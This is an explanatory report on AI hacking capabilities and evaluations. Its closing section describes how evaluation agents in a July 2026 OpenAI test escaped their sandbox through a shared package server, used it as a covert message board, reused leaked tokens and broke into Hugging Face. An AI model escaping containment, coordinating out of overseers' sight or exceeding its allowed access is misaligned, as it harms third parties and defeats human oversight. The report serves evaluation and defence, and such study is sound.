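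| Autonomy | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a human, who performs every action |
| A2 | Performs the steps that a human specifies |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a human sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human help |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works on many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures |

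| Correctness | How often delivered results hold up |
|---|---|
| C0 | Most do not, so the autonomy level does not count |
| C1 | Most do, but each is still worth checking |
| C2 | As often as an expert's, or about 90 per cent where nobody has published an expert rate |
| C3 | As often as an expert's, on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |

Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the autonomy level, because that check measures correctness. Lbath and colleagues separately rate finding a flaw, confirming it, patching it and checking the patch. They also record who could use the system and how strong the evidence was, ranging from a developer's own account to independent confirmation.

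In early 2024, language models mostly performed single steps, such as drafting a fix for a scanner alert (A2). Five results show the progress since then.

| Date | System | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Big Sleep, Google's agent | Found a zero-day in the database software SQLite | A3, C1 |
| June 2025 | XBOW, a commercial agent | Companies accepted 72 per cent of 886 closed reports as genuine | A4, C1 |
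| August 2025 | Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA | Found 86 per cent of the competition's flaws and patched 68 per cent of those | Benchmark only |
| October 2025 | CodeMender, Google DeepMind's agent | Contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects | A4, C1 for patching |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners | Assessors confirmed 90.6 per cent of 1,752 findings | A4, C3 |

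XBOW sent 1,060 reports in all. Its precision would be about 60 per cent if every report still open turned out to be wrong, and about 77 per cent if they all turned out to be right. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so part of that precision may be due to their work. If XBOW's result is excluded, agents first reached A4 in August 2025, when a system for Android apps had 97 per cent of its reported zero-days confirmed.

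The organisers of the DARPA competition planted the flaws, so they knew the total, which work on ordinary software cannot provide. Multiplying the two percentages shows that the finalists patched about 58 per cent of the planted flaws. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those programmers create by accident, so Lbath and colleagues treat the competition only as supporting evidence.

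Evidence is weaker for patching than for finding flaws. The best rating for patching (A4, C2) rests on Defense Factory, a service OpenAI runs for its partners. OpenAI reports that users later reversed 0.53 per cent of the fixes, but, as with other code, the fixes they kept can contain security flaws that nobody has noticed. Counting only results with checkable details or independent confirmation, agents first checked their own patches at A4 in September 2026. If developers' unconfirmed claims are also accepted, the date is almost a year earlier.

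The ratings call for some caution. Agents running Anthropic's models did most of the scoring, and an Anthropic model has the highest correctness rating. Two of the researchers scored the 16 most recent entries and at first agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only ten. After they wrote down their rules and had everything scored again, they agreed on 15. The ratings show the best documented results, so an ordinary user with an ordinary setup should expect worse.

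In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation chose outside systems to attack. They are the only group of systems whose A5 rating is based on independent confirmation.

### Claude Mythos Preview on real software

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the results up to 22 May of running Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The 90.6 per cent figure applies to a small part of these results.

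- The model produced 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has assessed it.
- It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.
- Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those.
- They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6 per cent) and 1,094 to be both real and of high or critical severity (62.4 per cent).

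The 90.6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about the 16,817 candidates that the model rated lower. Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws from the existing candidates, based on applying the 62.4 per cent rate to all 6,202 higher-rated ones. This estimate holds only if the 72 per cent not yet assessed resemble those already assessed.

Precision also does not measure how many flaws an agent misses. Suppose a library contains 1,000 vulnerabilities and an agent reports ten, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 90 per cent, but it has found only 0.9 per cent of the flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws the 1,000 projects contain, so nobody can calculate the share that Mythos Preview found. Fixing every reported flaw therefore does not show that the software is safe.

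Some of the strongest evidence comes from organisations that checked their own code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in the browser while testing Mythos Preview. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it. About 50 partners reported more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, but Anthropic has not said how many candidate flaws they reviewed to find these.

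Outsiders have criticised the open-source figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, but this slows outside checks of the results.

About five months into the project, Anthropic updated its public ledger of disclosed findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, and used these counts to question the claimed precision. Fixing a flaw takes longer than withdrawing a report, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but withdrawals already made up 9 per cent of the ledger's 2,736 entries, and most of the others had no outcome yet. In 18 cases,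 somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. This difference matters more for the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws than for the claim that the flaws exist. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own ranking of vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count from the ledger.

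Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its partner firms, not the maintainers, decide what counts as a true positive, and that these firms can be wrong. It says the number of patches is a more reliable measure, and reports that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026.

### How soon other systems followed

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Lbath and colleagues estimate how long such a lead lasts by comparing when the first system reached A4 with when the first system open to public sign-up and the first system using an open-weight model did so.

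| Task and correctness | Public system | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws, C1 | 5.0 months | 9.9 months |
| Confirming flaws, C1 | 2.3 months | 9.9 months |
| Finding or confirming flaws, C2 | 8.9 months | 13.7 months |

Each delay depends on one or two publications. Without the earliest source at either end, the 8.9-month delay could be anything from 0.2 to 9.7 months. Lbath and colleagues regard the delays as upper bounds because each one runs until somebody documents a result on real software, which may be long after the model became able to achieve it.

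Comparisons of the models themselves give shorter delays. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about eight months later. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM 5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic's partners gained access to Mythos Preview. When Anthropic compared the two on known flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 developed a complete exploit in 12 per cent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. If both made about that many attempts, chance could easily produce a two-point difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also put GLM 5.3 about four months behind the leading American models.

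No open-weight system has yet matched Mythos Preview's C3 rating on real software, so a browser benchmark may overstate how close these systems are to it. But in October 2026, a published harness using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro produced reports on one production codebase, and 94.5 per cent of them proved true.

A good harness can make up for some of the difference between models. AgentFlow, a system that searches for better harnesses, used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in Google's Chrome browser, all of which Google confirmed. Riegler and colleagues note that the search took 192 graphics processors seven days. Few people can afford that much computing, even though anyone can download an open-weight model.

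### What maintainers receive

The quality of the reports has changed quickly for the people who receive them. Curl, a tool and library for transferring data, has an estimated 30 billion installations and a small group of maintainers. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said he would ban anyone who submitted "AI slop". He had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help, according to a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Only about 5 per cent of the reports curl received that year described a real vulnerability.

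A false report takes little effort to generate, but a maintainer has to read it, try to reproduce the problem and work out why it fails. Curl paid rewards for valid reports, which gave people a reason to send many guesses. Stenberg (2026) explains in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project ended the rewards on 1 February 2026 because of junk reports. But in a conference talk around the same time, he described AI tools that had found flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

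The change came around March. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's April post, reports that submissions doubled again while the share confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent. Better models are probably part of the reason, and the end of the rewards may be another. By April Stenberg was spending hours a day on reports, many of them "really good", according to a post that Willison (2026) quoted. No vulnerability that people had found in curl over the previous few years was worse than medium severity.

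High-quality reports can have a confirmed share of only 16 per cent because a report can correctly identify a bug that is not a vulnerability. An example is the batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent to curl on 5 November 2026. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
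- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) identified a real defect, and 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. The batch's precision is therefore high if all real defects count and low if only vulnerabilities do. Curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the share counted as vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had earlier produced only five findings for curl, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. That is a higher share of vulnerabilities (20 per cent) but a much lower share of real defects (40 per cent). Results also differ greatly between projects. For example, wolfSSL confirmed 97 per cent of the reports it received.

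Many of the new reports describe combinations of options that no real application would use. Stenberg finds the reports far too long, but he praises the programs that now often come with them to reproduce a problem. Producing these programs used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work. A few proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix.

Accurate reports have turned out to be a heavier burden on maintainers than false ones, which they can discard. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers, who can also read the reports, slightly more time to exploit the bugs. When he wrote about the batch of 45, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

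## How sandbox tests of hacking ability are built and scored

Curl's maintainers had to judge each of the 45 reports by hand, and another project's maintainers might have judged them differently. Evaluators who want to compare models need quicker and more uniform results, so they build tests in which software checks whether an attack worked.

### The parts of a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to turn the leaky customer-list program into a test. She has to settle seven things.

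| Part | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Target | The vulnerable program on a virtual machine, with a flag (a random string) in a record that ordinary users cannot read |
| Instructions | "Retrieve the flag", plus a list of the machines the agent may attack |
| Tools | A command line, a debugger and the program's source code |
| Network access | The target machine only |
| Token budget | 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
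| Attempts | Ten |
| Scorer | A script that compares the agent's answer with the flag |

Each attempt produces a pass or a fail, a token count and a transcript of everything the agent did, and the ten attempts give a success rate. The tester needs the transcripts because the script checks only the flag, so an agent that guessed an administrator's password would pass without finding the flaw.

Real instructions can be more elaborate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, began one test on 25 July 2026 by instructing agents to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt also listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack, according to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

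Internet access makes a test more realistic but also riskier. AISI gave its agents access because real attackers use the internet, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that followed.

A score depends on all of these choices as well as on the model. When XBOW tested Claude Mythos Preview, losing access to the running system hurt the model's performance more than losing the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models without any supporting software, or harness, to measure what each could do alone. Only Claude Mythos completed the simulated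 intrusion, but the ranking no longer held once a harness was added, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill on one small target. The agent might have to work out what a compiled program does, break a weak encryption scheme or get past a website's login page. These tasks need few resources to run and are easy to score, so evaluators can use dozens of them.

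AISI has 96 tasks and sorts them into four levels of difficulty. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a subset of 70 that it uses for comparisons over time. Of those 70, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

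Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. AISI gave it about five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A year earlier, no model had completed any task at that level. The percentage is less precise than it looks if the full suite also has few expert tasks, because five attempts at one task are weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

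Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* why the institute moved beyond adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. These challenges are simpler and less realistic than actual attacks, and they rarely include the monitoring a defender would have. They also stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag set for that reason.

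### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a flaw in real software into an attack. The agent is usually told what the flaw is. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs and libraries, 185 from V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

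1. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. By default, it does not receive the fix, which would reveal the cause.
2. It develops an exploit and tries it on a separate target machine, which it can reset as often as it likes.
3. The target holds a freshly generated flag that the agent can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have.
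4. If the agent submits the right flag, a second agent reads the transcript and decides whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability.

An attempt counts as a success only if it passes both checks. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the software's standard defences switched off. The researchers then switched those defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

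| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Flags outnumber successes mostly because agents noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Occasionally an agent decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. The success count is useful to a maintainer who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, so Mythos Preview's 226 flags (25 per cent of tasks) indicate the threat better than its 157 successes (17 per cent).

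The defences stopped most of the exploits. They include randomising where a program's code and data sit in memory, so that an attacker cannot predict the locations. With the defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 29 per cent of its earlier successes and GPT-5.5 repeated 18 per cent. The comparison slightly overstates the defences' effect, because the models had only one more attempt at each task and could fail it for other reasons.

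An agent used as the judge can make mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 58 transcripts by hand. A judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, Claude wrongly gave credit for exploiting an unrelated bug. Claude was the only judge for the runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so those two success counts may be slightly too high.

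The highest achievable score is unknown because most tasks have no reference exploit and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. An agent given a task with no legitimate solution may look for an illegitimate one. Across all the experiments, including some longer runs, agents solved 239 different tasks, so at least that many are possible. Each model gets a single attempt at each task, partly because of cost. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark.

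OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a revised version with 869 tasks. This version keeps the environment offline throughout and stops agents from installing software during a run, partly to prevent reward hacking and partly to give them fewer ways to escape the sandbox.

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, but ExploitBench, another benchmark in the system card, does. ExploitBench has 41 known V8 vulnerabilities and 16 milestones for each, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. OpenAI combines the milestones from five attempts, and a vulnerability earns full marks if any one attempt reaches the last milestone. Astra scored 100 per cent, but some of its attempts may have failed.

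OpenAI also suspects that contamination inflated the score, because Astra had probably seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then tested it on 20 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination cannot explain all of its lead. It also found and used two zero-days during these tests.

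Some tests have no known flaw for the agent to find. The security company Irregular gives agents current software and devices and a goal, with no planted vulnerability and no set route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were only partly accurate. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges (14, 15 and 17 per cent). Astra did best on the easy ones (63 per cent), but did better on the hard ones (39 per cent) than on the medium ones (30 per cent). Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the most difficult category.

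### Switching off safeguards and raising budgets

Commercial models come with cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's classifiers off, and the agent succeeded 120 times. With the classifiers on and the same harness, it never succeeded. The classifiers stopped the agent before its first tool call in 88.2 per cent of cases, and the agent made no progress on an exploit in the rest.

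The zero is what an ordinary customer could have obtained by asking plainly, while the 120 is what someone might obtain by getting around the classifiers or stealing the model. Open-weight models carry a similar risk, because their users need not run any classifier. Evaluators who want to measure the worst case therefore ask the developer to turn the classifiers off, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that do this for approved researchers.

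Even then, the model may refuse because of its training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks, and each refusal counts as a failure, although it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, also occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but attempted them when AISI asked again.

Tests can also underestimate a model's ability by allowing too little time or too few tokens. Given six hours per task on ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, with roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A short test would have shown that Mythos Preview was better, but not that it would keep solving tasks if given more time. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its long simulations and says recent models would probably do even better with more.

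A large token budget can cost little. At list prices, an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these prices would deter an attacker who expects to earn thousands of dollars from a break-in.

### Cyber ranges

On a cyber range, an agent has to carry out a whole attack. It must find out which machines exist, take over one of them, look for passwords there and use them to reach the next one. A mistake or a forgotten detail early on can block the rest of the attack, as in the long office tasks described earlier.

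AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, and there are no defenders to notice it. AISI records whether the agent takes over the whole network and how many steps it completes.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in total, so the other seven averaged about 18, only a little more than Opus 4.6's average. Much of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the runs it finished.

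AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

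Counting the steps each model completes makes it possible to compare models that never finish. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI points out that when a run stalls, the step count doesn't show whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the newest result, which comes from a harder range. The range is a company network with stronger security and no planted route through it. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time it was used.

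The agents had to take control of the Windows computers in the fictional company's research department and prove it by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. They received only this objective. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

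AISI's technical report describes agents that formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), agents had not behaved this way in any of the institute's earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

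A misconfigured router in the range made the attack easier by letting the agents reach internal systems from the start. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The agents still had no login credentials. The results therefore show what the two models can do from inside such a network, but not whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range.

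### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. If a model finishes 3 of 10, its true rate (the share it would finish over a very large number of attempts) could well be 20 or 50 per cent. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 3 of 10, p is 0.3 and the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent.

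| Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
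| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The improvement from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The two versions had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If those successes were distributed at random among the attempts, the later version would get six or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is separate evidence that it was better.

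A single complete run is enough to prove that a model can do the whole attack under the test's conditions. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, an attacker who can retry has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Agents' results also vary from run to run on other ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, lists high variance between runs as one reason the systems it tested were not yet reliable attackers. The intervals account only for this variation, so they would not reveal a fault like the one with Zero Energy's router, which affects every run in the same direction.

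### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI tracks progress over several years with a measure like METR's time horizon, but based on hacking tasks and an 80 per cent success rate. It calculates this measure from its short, self-contained tasks rather than ranges, because two ranges would be too few. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

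In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate (16 × 2^(12/8)) and to 94 minutes at the faster rate (16 × 2^(12/4.7)). Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revised estimate does not depend on one unusual release.

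Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results reflected a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because the tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the data contain no failures to show where its limit lies.

AISI deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens per task for these tasks, far fewer than on the ranges. The low cap keeps results comparable with those of older models. It also makes models fail some tasks, and without those failures AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do and are a better guide to the rate of change than to any model's actual limit.

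Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar rate in a separate study. It tested ten security professionals for comparison and estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It put the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, but it measured this at a 50 per cent success rate, so the figure is not comparable with AISI's.

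### From scores to risk levels

Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it would remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026.

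The next level is Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions.

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached this level. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

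In addition to the benchmark tests, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas or direction. Up to 64 copies of the agent could work at once. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. A working attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

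Whether this meets the first condition depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's expert tests covered few targets. Irregular used Astra to find zero-days in databases, browsers and phones, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's system card gives numerical thresholds for its biology tests but none for cybersecurity, so the designation was a judgement by the company that sells the model.

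The judgement here was cautious, and later evidence supports it. Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition because the agents had only a goal and had to work out new methods, although the network was a simulation. Designating a model too early delays a product and inconveniences honest users, while doing so too late could give attackers the capability before the safeguards are ready.

Because of the designation, OpenAI encrypted Astra's model files, tightened the isolation of its tests and monitored all of the model's tool use, including within the company. At first, it also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

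One of OpenAI's internal tests measures whether models can break through sandboxes. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to run untrusted code, read files and filter network traffic, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one challenge and Astra solved ten. OpenAI surrounds these components with further layers of isolation, so it does not rely on any of them alone.

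## How OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026

OpenAI had several layers of protection around its hacking tests in July 2026. Agents taking the ExploitGym benchmark got past these protections, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The layers of containment

A sandbox for agents combines several controls, and each should still hold if another fails. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes the controls the company had before July.

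| Layer | Purpose | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Keeps an agent's commands away from other computers | Each run had its own container (a closed-off set of files and programs) inside a virtual machine |
| Network limits | Block connections that the task does not need | Rules varied by task, and these evaluations had no direct internet access |
| Credentials | Limit what an agent can do on the services it reaches | Many runs shared one login for the package server |
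| Shared services | Supply software and data without opening the network | An internal package server and, for some tasks, a controlled route to web pages |
| Monitoring | Tells people when something goes wrong | A security tool watched the network and accounts |

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working out what to do. The company used them on much of its other work but not on these evaluations.

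The package server was the weak point. Agents often need extra software, such as a library for reading a particular type of file. OpenAI did not want the agents' machines to contact public download sites directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by the company JFrog.

1. The agent asks the server for a package.
2. If the server has no copy, it fetches one from a public site.
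3. The server stores the copy in its cache and sends it to the agent.
4. The next agent that asks for the package gets the stored copy.

The network limits permit both connections, from the agent's machine to the server and from the server to the internet. If a flaw lets the agent choose the address in step 2, the agent can make the server fetch any page, which security specialists call server-side request forgery. The agent can then use the server's internet connection even though its own machine has none.

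The cache also gave machines that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another a way to communicate. Every agent could look at the cache, so an agent that could store text there could leave messages for the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, and that agents could post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

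### Messages in May and an alert in June

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to get the package server to fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. They used the login OpenAI had given them, so they did not have to exploit anything.

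On 26 May agents managed to use the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. The same day, agents that had the controlled route to web pages found six Hugging Face users' access tokens on the public internet. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further requests. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. Around the same time, one of its internal teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

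A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited an unknown flaw in the package server and became its administrators. The next day, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

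Heavy use by agents took down the package server late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that an unauthorised account and software letting agents run commands had been added to the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Rebuilding the server also erased the messages. The team removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the known route to administrator rights. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

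### From the restart to Hugging Face

The replacement server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses that afternoon, but by 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online, agents had used it to open a public web page.

Later on 8 July, agents set up new message boards, this time by writing messages as folder names. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages, according to METR.

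On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it then got out through the package server. Agents also took over a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using for a related hacking benchmark. This let them run programs outside OpenAI.

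On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them to the board. The intrusion then proceeded quickly, according to OpenAI's log.

| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server disclose its own secrets |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Credentials from that server appear on the message board |
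| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 11–12 July, around midnight | An agent gains administrator-level access to read the inventory of a cluster, a group of machines managed together |
| 12 July, 16:18 | Agents collect more credentials from servers in four cloud regions |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

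Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted the company the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.

By 19 July, agents were deep inside OpenAI's research network. An alert at 12:03 flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine that the package server ran on.

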